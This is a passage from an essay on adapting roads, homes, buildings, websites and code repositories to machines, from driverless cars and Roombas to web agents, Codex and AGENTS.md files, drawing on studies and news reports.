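Rules like these meet much of Robbins's demand to know a machine's boundaries, and they let a regulator shrink a domain without banning the machine. But they describe domains in ordinary categories, which can be too broad. "Freeway" covers both an open road at noon and the same road at night with two lanes coned off. California approved the whole category even though the cars could handle only part of it. A regulator could require companies to list such exceptions in advance, but the most harmful ones are likely to be those nobody anticipated.

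Approval rules do not favour better cars over better roads, so how a company enlarges its domain depends largely on who pays.

### Roads with sensors

China has spent public money on equipping its roads. In 2024 five ministries chose 20 cities and groups of cities for pilots of what they call vehicle-road-cloud integration. Cameras and radar at a junction detect vehicles and people, a roadside computer works out where they are going, and a radio sends the result to cars equipped to receive it. A central platform combines data from many junctions. The system can warn a car about a cyclist who is hidden behind a lorry and whom the car's own sensors could not detect.

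Beijing's plan covered about 6,050 junctions at a cost of roughly 9.9 billion yuan, or about 1.6 million yuan (some $230,000) per junction. The cost per car depends on how many cars use the equipment. Spread over 10,000 driverless taxis, the plan would cost nearly a million yuan per car, and buying each taxi better sensors would be much cheaper. Spread over five million ordinary cars with receivers, it would cost about 2,000 yuan per car. Roadside equipment therefore makes most sense once nearly all drivers have receivers, but they have little reason to want one until the equipment is installed.

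The results so far do not suggest that driverless cars need such roads. Baidu, which runs one of China's largest driverless taxi services, has taken its cars to Hong Kong and Dubai, outside the Chinese pilots. Cameras that adjust traffic lights to the length of the queue can shorten delays, but they help human drivers just as much.

The United States has tried the same idea on a smaller scale. In 2020 Michigan announced a corridor for connected and automated vehicles along about 40 miles between Detroit and Ann Arbor, in partnership with the company Cavnue. By 2024 it had a three-mile pilot on Interstate 94. The federal government had earlier spent more than $45 million on connected-vehicle pilots in New York, Tampa and Wyoming. In 2020 the communications regulator gave more than half of the radio band reserved for such systems to other uses, such as Wi-Fi, and required the rest to move to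 a newer radio standard, so agencies that had installed the older radios would have to replace them.

That episode shows a general disadvantage of adapting the road. A company can update its cars' software overnight in every city, whereas a roadside radio helps only the cars that pass it and has to last for years while the cars change. A factory owner can keep a robot and its surroundings compatible by buying them together, but on a street a public agency usually buys the surroundings and private companies build the machines.

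Cheaper forms of enveloping may do better. The US Department of Transportation supports a common data format in which road agencies can publish closures, so that a car could receive the information before it reached the cones. This would be clearly useful, given Waymo's year on the freeways. But road crews would have to adjust to the cars by reporting their closures. If cars came to depend on the data, a crew that forgot to report a closure, or moved its cones at short notice, might be in more danger than before.

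### Asking pedestrians to be predictable

In 2018 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, suggested that people should do some of the adjusting to driverless cars. He was on the board of Drive.ai, a start-up that was about to run driverless vans in Frisco, Texas. A reporter from The Verge asked him how such vehicles would cope with somebody on a pogo stick. Ng thought that many could handle a person bouncing across a pedestrian crossing, but that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be dangerous anyway. He said companies should work with governments to ask people to be lawful and considerate, rather than build AI to solve the pogo-stick problem.

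The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the great promise of self-driving cars had been to end traffic deaths, but now it seemed that everybody had to be retrained first. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told Bloomberg that Ng was moving the goalposts. He said that if safe driverless cars had to be kept apart from people, we already had them in the form of trains.

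Ng answered that people have always changed their behaviour to suit new forms of transport. They learned not to stand on railway tracks and to take care around school buses because children may run out. He is right about the history, but a railway track takes up a narrow strip of land, while streets run past nearly everybody's front door. In the school-bus example, drivers adjust for the benefit of children, whereas Ng was more or less asking pedestrians to adjust for the benefit of driverless cars.

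His request that people be predictable is modest for adults on highways. It is less reasonable on a residential street, where some people can't be. A four-year-old will chase a ball, and a man with dementia may stop halfway across the road. A car that is safe only around considerate adults isn't safe enough to drive there. Waymo's figures suggest that the request was also largely unnecessary, because its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, even though cities had not retrained anyone.

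### How jaywalking became an offence

Pedestrians have given way to a new machine before, when cars arrived. The historian Peter Norton describes how this happened in American cities in the 1910s and 1920s in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). Before then, people generally regarded the street as a place for everyone. They walked in it and crossed where they liked, vendors sold from carts, and children played. The public and the courts tended to hold a motorist responsible if he hit somebody, because he had brought the dangerous machine into the street.

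Cars killed more than 200,000 Americans during the 1920s, many of them pedestrians and children. Cities held parades and put up monuments to the dead. In 1923 more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device that limited it to 25 miles an hour. The law would have adapted cars to the street, but car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned hard against it, and voters rejected it.

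After this, Norton argues, the industry and its allies worked to redefine the street as a place for cars. "Jay" was slang for an ignorant country person, and a "jaywalker" was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Motoring groups spread the word as an insult, and Boy Scouts handed out cards telling pedestrians how to cross. A manufacturers' association offered newspapers free accident reports that tended to blame pedestrians. Motoring clubs sponsored safety lessons that taught children to stay out of the road. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted traffic rules that restricted where pedestrians could cross, which influenced a model ordinance that cities across the country copied.

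The campaign worked partly because it made sense for each pedestrian to comply. Once a street was full of fast cars, a child was safer on the pavement whatever the law said, so her parents had good reason to teach her to stay there. But every child who stayed out of the road also made it easier to drive fast there, which gave pedestrians more reason to keep out of it.

This looks like drift in that people changed the rules and later the layout of streets to suit a machine, and those who wanted to walk or play there were worse off in that respect, though many also gained from being able to drive. It is less clear that nobody chose the overall result. Motoring groups had a plan for the street and largely got their way, and Cincinnati's voters made a deliberate decision. But nobody voted on the eventual result, in which large parts of many American cities are hard to live in without a car. That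 came from thousands of separate decisions about roads, parking and where to build houses.

The legal changes have been easier to reverse than the physical ones. Since 2023, police in California have been allowed to stop people for jaywalking only when there is an immediate danger of a collision, and New York City has legalised crossing outside a crosswalk. Narrowing a six-lane road costs far more than repealing a fine, and it does little for people whose nearest shop is five miles away.

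Driverless cars could instead give pedestrians more control of the street. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball treats crossing the road as a game of chicken. A pedestrian normally waits because the driver might be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. If she knows a car will always brake for her, she can step out whenever she likes. Children might get some of the street back, but passengers would travel slowly in busy areas.

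The cars' operators would then have a commercial reason to ask for fences along the pavement or stricter enforcement of crossing rules, even though the cars could already cope with pedestrians safely. A city council could refuse, and would find this easier before most of its voters relied on the cars.

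## Homes and buildings: from robot vacuum cleaners to humanoids

At home, the person who rearranges a room for a machine usually owns the machine and has to live in the room. Floridi's example of how this could go wrong is the Roomba, a round robot vacuum cleaner that the American company iRobot launched in 2002. In his 2014 book, he warned that we might end up building houses with round walls, and furniture with legs high enough for a Roomba to pass underneath. He called the example trivial and added that he wished his own house were more Roomba-friendly.

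The walls are round because a round robot can't reach all the way into a right-angled corner. A robot of radius *r* touches both walls but misses an area of *r*²(1 − π/4) between them. For a robot 34 centimetres across, that is about 62 square centimetres, slightly more than the area of a playing card. A side brush can sweep out some of the dust, but if the corner had the same radius as the robot, the robot would miss nothing.

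Manufacturers have adapted robot vacuum cleaners to square rooms, and some models now have a flat front or a brush that extends into corners. Builders do not seem to have started curving walls to suit the robots. Square rooms, which Floridi himself attributes to bricks and circular saws, predate the robots and would cost far too much to replace.

Furniture is cheaper to change, and his warning has partly come true there. Japanese shops advertise sofas and beds as *runbaburu*, or "Roombable", if they have about ten centimetres of clearance underneath. This looks harmless, since someone who already needs a new sofa loses little by choosing one with longer legs. It would become drift only if low sofas became hard to find and people who liked them had to do without.

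### What households changed for the Roomba

*Housewives or Technophiles?* (Sung, Grinter and colleagues, 2008) reported that 180 of 379 Roomba owners surveyed (48%) had modified their homes for the robot. The practice, already known as "roombarization", usually meant clearing away wires, moving furniture or tucking in rug tassels. Most made the changes after getting the robot, but 38 owners made them before first running it. Owners classed as technical were more likely to make changes (55%, against 40% of the others), perhaps because they enjoyed it.

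More than 90% of the responses came through an advertisement on San Francisco Craigslist, so the 48% is not a reliable estimate for owners in general. The survey also missed people who had given up on their robots, and they may have been the least willing to rearrange a room.

Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010), in *Domestic Robot Ecology*, avoided part of this problem by giving Roombas to 30 households around Atlanta that had never owned a robotic appliance. The researchers made 149 visits over about six months. At the start, every household expected to use the robot throughout the home. The robots then broke a full-length mirror, sucked up toys and damaged furniture. People began folding up rugs and clearing the floor before each run. Some made lasting changes, such as putting a book under a lamp so the robot would not try to climb its base, or cutting the tassels off a rug.

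They also lowered their expectations. One household planned to have the robot clean three floors but used it only in busy areas such as the living room and kitchen. Like Waymo choosing its streets, the households mostly picked places the machine could handle instead of altering the rest. One man had said beforehand that he would rather not have a robot if he had to clear up for it, and he stopped after a few attempts.

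Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, did a similar study with nine households around Lausanne, Switzerland. After six months, three households had made the robot part of their routine, four used it occasionally and two had stopped. One of the enthusiasts lived alone and lifted his coffee table onto the sofa before every run. A woman with Persian carpets let the robot clean only her kitchen. Most households disliked adjusting their homes, and doing so was harder where several people had to agree to the changes.

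Some people were glad they had made the changes, though. One family bought covers for television cables that had long annoyed the mother. The 71-year-old woman with the Persian carpets felt sorry for the robot when it kept bumping into newspapers she had kept in her living room for more than two years. She cleared them away and enjoyed the space. Other people could not reasonably adapt their homes to the robot. According to NSF, the US government's science funding agency, a family with many fringed rugs in an older home concluded that "this robot was not designed for this kind of house".

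The studies support Floridi's claims that early domestic robots needed adapted surroundings and that people would do the adapting. But the people who moved the furniture had chosen to do so, and apart from the tassels, they could put nearly everything back in an afternoon. Those who found it too much trouble could go back to an ordinary vacuum cleaner. In Floridi's parable of the marriage to a machine, divorce is not an option, but two of the nine households in Lausanne had stopped using their Roombas within six months.

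### Newer models need less help

The early Roombas had no map and found most obstacles by hitting them. Later robot vacuum cleaners use lasers or cameras to map a home, and in 2021 iRobot began selling a model that recognises and avoids cables, socks and pet mess. Some recent machines can climb over raised door sills, and in 2025 the Chinese company Roborock introduced one with an arm for picking up socks. Much of the preparation that households did for the first Roombas is therefore less necessary now.

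People sometimes still have to clear the floor for a robot vacuum cleaner. One participant in *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home* (2023) moved objects out of the way so that hers would not get stuck. She did not want a robot to decide for itself when to clean, because then she would have to "run around and get all the stuff away". For her, a more independent robot could mean more work at a worse time, unless it could also cope with the clutter.

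*Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation* (Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues, 2021) studied 24 Danish households that owned 21 different models of robot vacuum cleaner, floor mopper or lawnmower. The physical environment was still one of its three main themes, and another was what owners do when a robot breaks down. Some newer machines have docking stations that empty the dust and wash the mops. These take up more floor than a simple charger, and a few need a water pipe and a drain.

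Lawnmowers have followed a similar course. Schneiders and colleagues describe how a researcher named Verne studied her own garden after she got a robot mower. She did less gardening by hand but more work as an engineer and electrician, and fitting the garden to the robot changed the layout in ways she had not expected. Many newer mowers navigate by satellite or camera and don't need the border wire in Floridi's example. Some need an antenna in the garden, but that is less trouble than burying a wire around every flower bed.

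### Buildings designed for robots

Some researchers want to plan for robots from the start rather than leave owners to make changes such as folding up rugs. Schneiders and colleagues cite work by Elara and others, who want to move from "designing robots" to "designing for robots". Their four principles for designing a room or an object are observability, accessibility, activity and safety. Roughly, a robot should be able to perceive the things around it, reach them and do its task with them, without putting anyone in danger. In *Towards Robotic Things in Society*, Loke (2019) uses Floridi's idea of the envelope and calls such work "terraforming". One of his examples is a shopping mall with beacons that tell drones and robots exactly where they are.

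Japan has made this public policy. In 2019 its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry set up a task force of robot makers and companies that might use their robots, and began to promote what it calls a "robot-friendly environment". Because a robot customised for one building is expensive, the ministry wanted customers to alter their buildings and working methods so that they could buy cheaper standard robots. It concentrated at first on building management, shops and food production, and subsidised development and trials.

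Lifts were an obvious place to start adapting buildings for robots, because a wheeled delivery robot usually cannot press the button. Manufacturers' control systems differed, so a robot company might have to arrange a separate connection for every make of lift. In 2022, property, lift and robot companies formed an association that publishes common rules for the messages between robots and lifts. The robot calls the lift by radio, waits for a signal that the doors are open, drives in and reports that it is inside. Other doors in the building can work in much the same way. Public money paid for some of the development, but a landlord who wants robots in an existing building still has to pay for the connection.

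Ready-made meals were more difficult. Workers in Japanese food factories fill many of the trays by hand, and soft, sticky foods such as potato salad are hard for a machine to pick up in equal portions. The ministry's projects therefore looked at how the food was arranged as well as at the robots. A robot that cannot lean a prawn against rice might be able to place it in its own compartment. This makes the lunch slightly plainer, which hardly matters, but diners, unlike Roomba owners, did not choose the change.

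The South Korean internet company Naver paid for its own robot-friendly building, a second headquarters called 1784 that opened near Seoul in 2022. About a hundred wheeled robots deliver parcels, coffee and lunches to the staff. Most of the robots' computing happens on Naver's servers, which they reach over a private 5G network. They also have their own lift, with several cars that circulate between the floors. Naver owns the building and developed the robots, so it can keep them compatible, as Amazon does in its warehouses. The building is also partly a showroom for the technology, which Naver hopes to sell.

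A building can have many robots without being well suited to them. The Henn na Hotel in Nagasaki opened in 2015 with robots as its main attraction. In January 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the hotel had retired more than half of its 243 robots because they made too much work for the staff. Two robot luggage carriers could reach only about two dozen of the more than 100 rooms, and could break down in rain or snow. The talking doll in one guest's room kept waking him because it mistook his snoring for a request.

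### Wheelchairs and robots

Level floors, wide corridors and automatic doors help people in wheelchairs as much as they help wheeled robots. Robots have often benefited from ramps and lifts that disabled people had already won through campaigns and laws such as the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990.

Other alterations help only the robot. A lift that robots call by radio does not help a woman who cannot reach the button, unless she can also call it from her phone. She cannot ride in Naver's robot lift either, though it may leave more room for her in the ordinary ones. There is little published evidence on whether disabled staff and visitors have benefited from the Japanese programme or from Naver's 1784 building.

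Robots can also get in the way. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user and doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing a road when she found a delivery robot blocking the kerb ramp she needed to leave it, with traffic about to start moving. She got past, and the university suspended the trial. The ramp was there for people like her, and a machine that used the same ramp had made it harder for her to use. Loke imagines shoppers followed by groups of robots carrying their bags, and suggests that councils might require permits or limit the numbers. Without such limits, pavements might become hard to use through drift, as each shopper reasonably brought one more robot.

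### Humanoids for rooms made for people

Companies that build humanoid robots are trying to avoid altering the building. Stairs, door handles, worktops and scissors already suit the human body, so a roughly human-shaped machine could in principle use all of them. It might also do many chores that would not individually justify a special machine. These are stronger reasons for giving a robot hands than legs, because most chores happen on flat floors, where a wheeled base is cheaper and much less likely to fall over.

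Humanoids are only a partial counterexample to the enveloping argument. A kitchen is already a kind of envelope for people, with worktops at waist height and cups that fit the hand. A humanoid benefits from this design without anyone having to change it. If humanoids work well in ordinary homes, the design of those homes will have helped, even though nobody adapted them for a machine.

Most of the best evidence comes from controlled settings. Figure staged the kitchen run in which its robot reloaded a dishwasher. In *RoboRSI* (2026), a one-armed wheeled robot, not a humanoid, learned to clear objects off a floor over 104 development runs. It put nothing away in the earliest run the researchers chose to display. Later it finished whole tasks, including one scene with five objects and another with four, although a poor run followed some of the good ones. The researchers varied some of the objects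 and containers, but they kept the robot's map fixed and restored the same basic layout before every run, which few families do before cleaning a room.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept in a real workplace, but a production line is among the most orderly places a robot could work. Homes are less orderly, and chores there involve many actions in a row. If each action succeeded 96% of the time, independently of the others, a robot would complete a chore of ten actions about two times in three, and one of 61 actions, like Figure's, about one time in twelve. For an even chance of completing all 61, it would need to succeed at each nearly 99% of the time. The real odds may be better, because a robot that notices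 a mistake can try again if it hasn't broken anything.

General-purpose language models can now control humanoids too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several of them a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model not built specifically to control robots, but a simulation's conditions are easier to control than those of any building. The physics is only approximate, nothing wears out, and a failed attempt does no harm.

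A customer's home is a harder test, because the maker cannot arrange it. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid Neo in October 2025, it offered remote help with chores the robot could not yet do. The owner books a session, and a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through Neo's cameras and moves its arms. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried Neo before the launch, and a person controlled everything she saw it do. Neo took about a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to put three items in the dishwasher. Merritt reported that it still needed help in February 2026.

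When a remote operator handles the difficult tasks, the household is buying some human labour along with the robot, as with Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The owner may not have to move any furniture, but she has to decide when a stranger can see inside her home. 1X lets her blur people in the operator's view and put rooms off limits. These choices are also ways of adapting the household to the robot, and guests and children may have no say in them.

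Better robots would need fewer operators, but people might still adapt to them. A family could start keeping the cups where the robot looks for them, and a visiting grandmother might no longer be able to find one. That would be a small loss and easy to reverse. If architects began to assume that every home had a robot and put the cupboards out of people's reach, that would be harder to reverse, though there is no sign of this yet.

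### How Floridi's household forecasts have turned out

In his 2019 article, Floridi made three forecasts about machines that resemble people or do their housework. The first was that household androids like TEO were not the future. A team at Carlos III University of Madrid built TEO, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall and weighing 80 kilograms, in 2012. It could climb stairs, open doors and eventually iron a shirt, if somebody put the shirt on the ironing board. Juan Victores, a member of the team, said, "We will have robots like TEO in our homes." Floridi strongly doubted it, because he thought that copying the way people do a task gave up the enormous advantage of enveloping.

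Second, he expected the future to look more like Effie and FoldiMate, two box-shaped machines then in development. Effie was to dry and iron clothes, and FoldiMate was to fold them. This forecast has gone badly. Effie does not appear to have reached the shops. FoldiMate's maker showed prototypes at trade fairs for several years but closed without bringing the machine to market. The company behind Laundroid, a Japanese folding machine the size of a wardrobe, went bankrupt in April 2019, the month after Floridi's article appeared.

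The folding machines probably failed partly because they left the hardest job to the customer. Unlike a plate, which keeps its shape and can be dropped into a rack, a shirt comes out of the dryer in a different heap each time. FoldiMate's user had to clip on each garment by hand, and picking up a shirt and straightening it is already a good part of folding it. Floridi had seen the problem in 2014, when he wrote that ironing takes so long because it is difficult to find the right envelope. In 2019 he allowed that such machines might be expensive or work poorly, but said "the logic is the correct one". No one has yet made that logic profitable for folding.

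Other ways of enveloping laundry have done better. Steam cabinets such as LG's Styler, which loosen the creases in hanging clothes, have sold well in South Korea, though they don't press a shirt as sharply as an iron. Manufacturers also treat cotton with resins so that it creases less. Like Nike's shoe without laces to tie, the non-iron shirt removes most of the task without a robot.

Machines with arms have begun to fold laundry. In early 2026 the American start-up Weave Robotics offered Isaac 0, a stationary two-armed robot, for about $8,000. Remote staff correct it when it gets stuck. It falls between a box-like appliance and an android, because it handles loose clothes as a person would but cannot walk.

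Floridi's doubt about androids therefore looks too strong, although Victores has not been proved right either. Companies now sell humanoids for the home, but they are expensive and some still need people to operate them. Where a good purpose-built machine exists, such as the dishwasher, the humanoid loads it, which fits Floridi's view of the washing itself. Purpose-built machines have never handled the loading, sorting and putting away, and a robot with hands seems more likely to succeed at those tasks, so a household could well end up with both.

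Floridi's third forecast was that a team of androids winning the football World Cup is science fiction. In his terms, football is simple but difficult, the reverse of chess. So far he is right. In June 2025, four teams of humanoids played three-a-side football in Beijing without human control, and the team from Tsinghua University won the final 5–3. The robots often fell over, and staff carried some off on stretchers. RoboCup, an international robotics competition, aims to have humanoids beat the human world champions by 2050.

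## Websites and code repositories rebuilt for AI agents

An AI agent that shops through a web browser is in much the same position as a humanoid robot in a kitchen, because both work in places that people designed for themselves. But a website is easier to alter than a kitchen. A shop can add a second version of its pages for machines without changing the version its customers use. Enveloping a website this way costs fairly little, but whether it stays harmless depends on what happens to the pages for people.

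### The Semantic Web

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, wanted to adapt it to software agents long before such agents worked. In *The Semantic Web*, Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila (2001) imagined a brother and sister, Pete and Lucy, whose mother needs physiotherapy. Lucy's agent looks up the treatment, finds well-rated clinics within 20 miles that the mother's insurance covers, and looks for free appointments that fit the family's diaries. Pete dislikes the result because he would have to drive home in rush hour, so his agent finds a closer clinic.

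These agents would not need to understand English, because the clinic's office manager would have labelled its page for them. Each label is a triple, like a subject, verb and object, such as "Dr Hartman", "works at", "this clinic". Each part of the triple has its own web identifier, which prevents confusion between similar terms. Berners-Lee and his co-authors give the example of a man who hires clowns to deliver balloons to his customers. The clown company copies his address list without knowing that it contains billing addresses, many of them post office boxes, so the clowns end up entertaining postal workers. If street addresses and postal addresses had different identifiers, a program could tell them apart.

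The Semantic Web was a plan to envelop the whole web, but Floridi, who is known for the enveloping argument, thought it would fail. His 2009 paper *Web 2.0 vs. the Semantic Web* argued that the plan was either science fiction or trivial. Computers would need true AI to grasp the meaning of pages, and he considered true AI a dream. Common data formats were feasible and useful, but only in narrow, standardised areas, such as a catalogue of DVDs. He also thought the labels were brittle. A restaurant gains little by labelling itself in the approved way until many other restaurants do the same. He also wrote that "what an ontology does not catalogue, the user cannot see," and no ontology, or scheme of categories, covers everything a customer may care about, such as a romantic atmosphere.

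Floridi was largely right about the labels. Many shops mark up products and prices for search engines, but office managers never described the rest of the web in triples. He was much less right about the machines, because most of what the Semantic Web promised has come from better machines rather than better-labelled pages. A language model can read Dr Hartman's hours off an ordinary page, and Lucy would get her appointment even though Floridi would deny that the model understands them.

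### How an agent uses a page made for people

A web agent repeatedly receives a description of the current page and chooses an action, such as clicking, typing or opening an address. Lù, Kamath and colleagues explain in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) that this description can take several forms, each with drawbacks.

A screenshot of a web page is compact, but it leaves out whatever is not visible, such as the options in a closed menu. The page's code includes those options, but also so much layout and internal labelling that it can exceed a million tokens, the fragments of text that models process and companies charge for. At $2 per million tokens, a 20-step task would cost about $40 if the agent read a million tokens of code at each step. An agent can also use the accessibility tree, a list of the page's headings, links and buttons that browsers build for the screen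 readers blind people use. It is much shorter than the code, but if a shop never labelled its basket icon, the list may contain only an unnamed button.

In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) sort web agents' failures into four kinds. An agent may miss information, choose the wrong one of two similar buttons, make a click that doesn't register, or decide badly despite having all the relevant information. A better page can help with the first three. Websites also deliberately block agents with CAPTCHAs, which have become harder for people too as agents have learned to solve them.

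### Proposals for a second web

Lù and colleagues think that researchers should stop training agents to use web pages as people do, and that sites should offer agents their own interface. Their six principles are that the interface should follow a common standard, keep people in control, guard against malicious agents and content, give agents only the information they need, cost little to host, and be easy for a site's developers to maintain. An agent could then use the same high-level action, such as sorting products by price, on every shop's site. A site could queue agents to avoid slowing down for people, and could allow agents fewer actions than human customers.

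The proposal has no prototype, by design, so there is nothing to test yet. But it avoids one weakness of the Semantic Web. In Floridi's example, a restaurant gained nothing by being the only one to label itself, whereas today's agents can fall back on ordinary pages, so the first restaurant to add an interface for them could benefit at once.

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) go further in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, arguing that an agent acting for a person should have that person's right to visit a site. The agent would identify itself with every request, and the site would limit its request rate instead of blocking it. They are responding to a dispute over AI access to websites. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers unless a site's owner allowed them. By mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler was fetching 73,000 pages for every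 visitor it sent back to a site.

Bandara and colleagues propose that each site publish one layer for people and another for agents, but only "during a transition period", after which publishers would move towards a standard that puts agents first. Lù and colleagues want to add something for agents, whereas this proposal would eventually make the web mainly for agents instead of people.

### What sites have put in place

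The most visible adaptation so far is llms.txt, a plain-text file that summarises a site and links to its most important pages. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of Answer.AI and fast.ai, proposed it in 2024. Search Engine Land, citing data from the HTTP Archive's survey of websites, describes it as one of the few signs that site owners make any decisions primarily for language models.

Estimates of how many sites use llms.txt vary widely. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found the file on 28% of 137,210 domains, but all of these use Ahrefs' web analytics, so their owners probably care more than most about being found. SE Ranking's *Does LLMs.txt impact your AI visibility and citations?* puts the figure at about 10% of nearly 300,000 domains. Rankability's *llms.txt Adoption Research Report* (2026) confirmed a file on 9.3% of the 1,000 most popular domains, but the status of another 47% was unknown.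 In a larger sample of over three million sites, Originality.ai counted 4,088 files in June 2025 and 36,120 in May 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). The later count is still only about 1% of the sample.

Hardly any machine seems to read these files. Ahrefs found that 97% of those in its sample never received a request. Common Crawl, which archives the web, cites a test in which the marketing company Semrush watched one site's logs for two months and saw no visits from four well-known AI crawlers. SE Ranking found no correlation between having the file and how often AI systems cite a site. A software company may still benefit if its customers use coding assistants, as Search Engine Land suggests, but the file is unlikely to bring more visitors to a business such as a pet shop.

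An llms.txt file does no harm, since it is separate from the pages people read. But it shows that counting adaptations is a poor way to measure how necessary they are for machines. Site owners can adapt their sites because of a rumour that they will benefit.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets agents call functions as well as read text. A company runs a server that lists functions, such as searching a catalogue or booking a table, and describes each one and the inputs it requires. The agent picks a function, sends the inputs and receives the result as data. Because the standard is open, developers do not have to write a separate connection for every pairing of agent and service. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025, but this does not measure how much agents use them. There is some evidence that the approach helps.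 In a 2025 study of simulated online shops, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer found that agents did better and used fewer tokens through MCP than by browsing ordinary pages.

Some sites also give agents plain-text copies of their pages, without the menus and layout code. This saves tokens, but the content of the two versions can end up different, and an agent or person who sees only one may not notice.

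### Buying a kettle twice

Suppose Maria asks her agent for a kettle that costs under £40, holds at least 1.5 litres, is in stock and can be returned within 30 days. On a website made for people, the agent could go wrong at any step. It has to close a cookie notice, search for kettles and open a menu of filters that its screenshot didn't show. It then finds a dozen products with identical "Add" buttons. One kettle's capacity appears only in a photograph, and the returns policy is on another page. After adding a kettle to the basket, the agent has to decline an extended warranty before it reaches the payment form.

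With an agent interface, the agent sends a single request with the price limit, minimum capacity and other conditions. The shop returns a few records, each with an identifying number, a price, a stock level, a returns period and the time it was last updated. The agent can therefore look up a kettle, as a till does with a barcode, instead of having to recognise it. It sends the chosen kettle's number to a second function, which adds the kettle to the basket. The agent then asks Maria to approve the total before it pays.

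Elnaffar and Rashidi built two versions of an online shop with the same products and prices. The agent-ready version offered its product data in structured files, labelled more of its controls and attached product numbers and stock levels to its buttons. Three models each attempted five tasks ten times on each version. They fully succeeded in 89.3% of runs on the agent-ready site and 49.3% on the other. They averaged 6.5 steps on the first and 9.3 on the second. The largest gain was in extracting product details, where success rose from 23% to 100%. Success on questions about shop policies rose only from 73% to 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

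This is good evidence that adapting a page can help, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence comes from one prototype and from models that were already old when the study appeared in July 2026. The agent-ready site also had clearer product information and extra evidence for its claims, which may explain some of the improvement.

Maria saves time, but Floridi's warning about ontologies applies to her. The records may have no field for whether a kettle is noisy or ugly, and if she never looks at the page, she won't find out until her kettle arrives.

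Her neighbour Tom has no agent and does his own shopping. He loses nothing as long as the shop keeps its ordinary pages in good order. But if most orders came through agents, the shop would have less reason to maintain its photographs and filters, and might offer some discounts only through the interface. If other shops did the same, the result would be drift, at Tom's expense. If shops stopped publishing pages for people altogether, he would need an agent to buy a kettle, on whatever terms the agent's maker set. There is little sign of this yet, and shops have a good reason to keep customers like Tom, who sometimes buy more than they came for.

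### Labels that also help people

Some changes for agents directly help disabled people. Elnaffar and Rashidi's agent-ready shop had more aria-labels, which are text in a page's code that names a control. Screen readers speak these names aloud, so a blind customer can use the same label as an agent to find out which kettle a button will buy. In buildings, robots benefited from ramps that disabled people had already won. On the web, disabled people could benefit from changes made for agents, because a shop that ignored blind customers for years may label its buttons once agents are spending money.

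Changes that help AI agents only partly overlap with those that help disabled people. Structured data files are not much use to someone with a screen reader, and a label full of stock codes would be tiresome to hear. Elnaffar and Rashidi did not test their shop with disabled people, which would be the obvious way to find out which labels serve both them and AI agents.

### A repository arranged for Codex

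A repository is a shared store where programmers keep a program's code, documentation and change history. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and decided never to write code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. Five months later the repository held about a million lines of code, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

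Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames more on Codex's environment than on Codex itself. Whenever Codex failed, the engineers asked what it lacked and had it build the missing tool or write the missing document. They let it start its own copy of the program, click through it in a browser and search the logs. They moved decisions from chat threads and people's memories into the repository, because Codex could not see them anywhere else. They also divided the program into fixed layers and had automatic checks reject any code that violated the divisions, with error messages that included instructions for fixing it.

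The engineers organised all this primarily for Codex. They favoured "boring" technologies, which agents tend to handle well, and sometimes had Codex rewrite part of an outside library because that was easier than working around its quirks. Lopopolo accepts that the code's style doesn't always match human preferences.

This enveloping is as thorough as any factory's and fits Floridi's account well. But no other team built the same product without the preparation, so nobody knows how much of the speed came from it. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. She also finds no explanation of how the team verified that the program did what it should. That is slightly harsh, since Codex did run the program and record videos of its fixes, but an agent that tests its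 own work can make the same mistake in the test as in the code.

### Instruction files

A smaller adaptation is a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells coding agents how a project works. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. OpenAI's team first tried a single long file, but it left less room in the agent's context for the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that pointed to other documents.

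The first controlled results came from *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which Codex recreated 124 small code changes from 10 repositories, with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell from 99 seconds to 70, and the median amount of text the agent produced fell by 17%. The researchers did not test whether the code was correct.

Two studies tested whether context files such as AGENTS.md help coding agents, and found no clear benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) ran four agents on 138 tasks from repositories whose developers had provided such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could be chance, while files generated by the agents themselves lowered it slightly. Context files also increased costs by over 20% on average. *Do Context Files Help Coding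 Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used newer models. With the file, Claude Code's success rate rose from 53% to 56% of runs, and Codex's fell from 59% to 57%. The study used only 15 to 17 tasks, so it would often have missed even a large effect.

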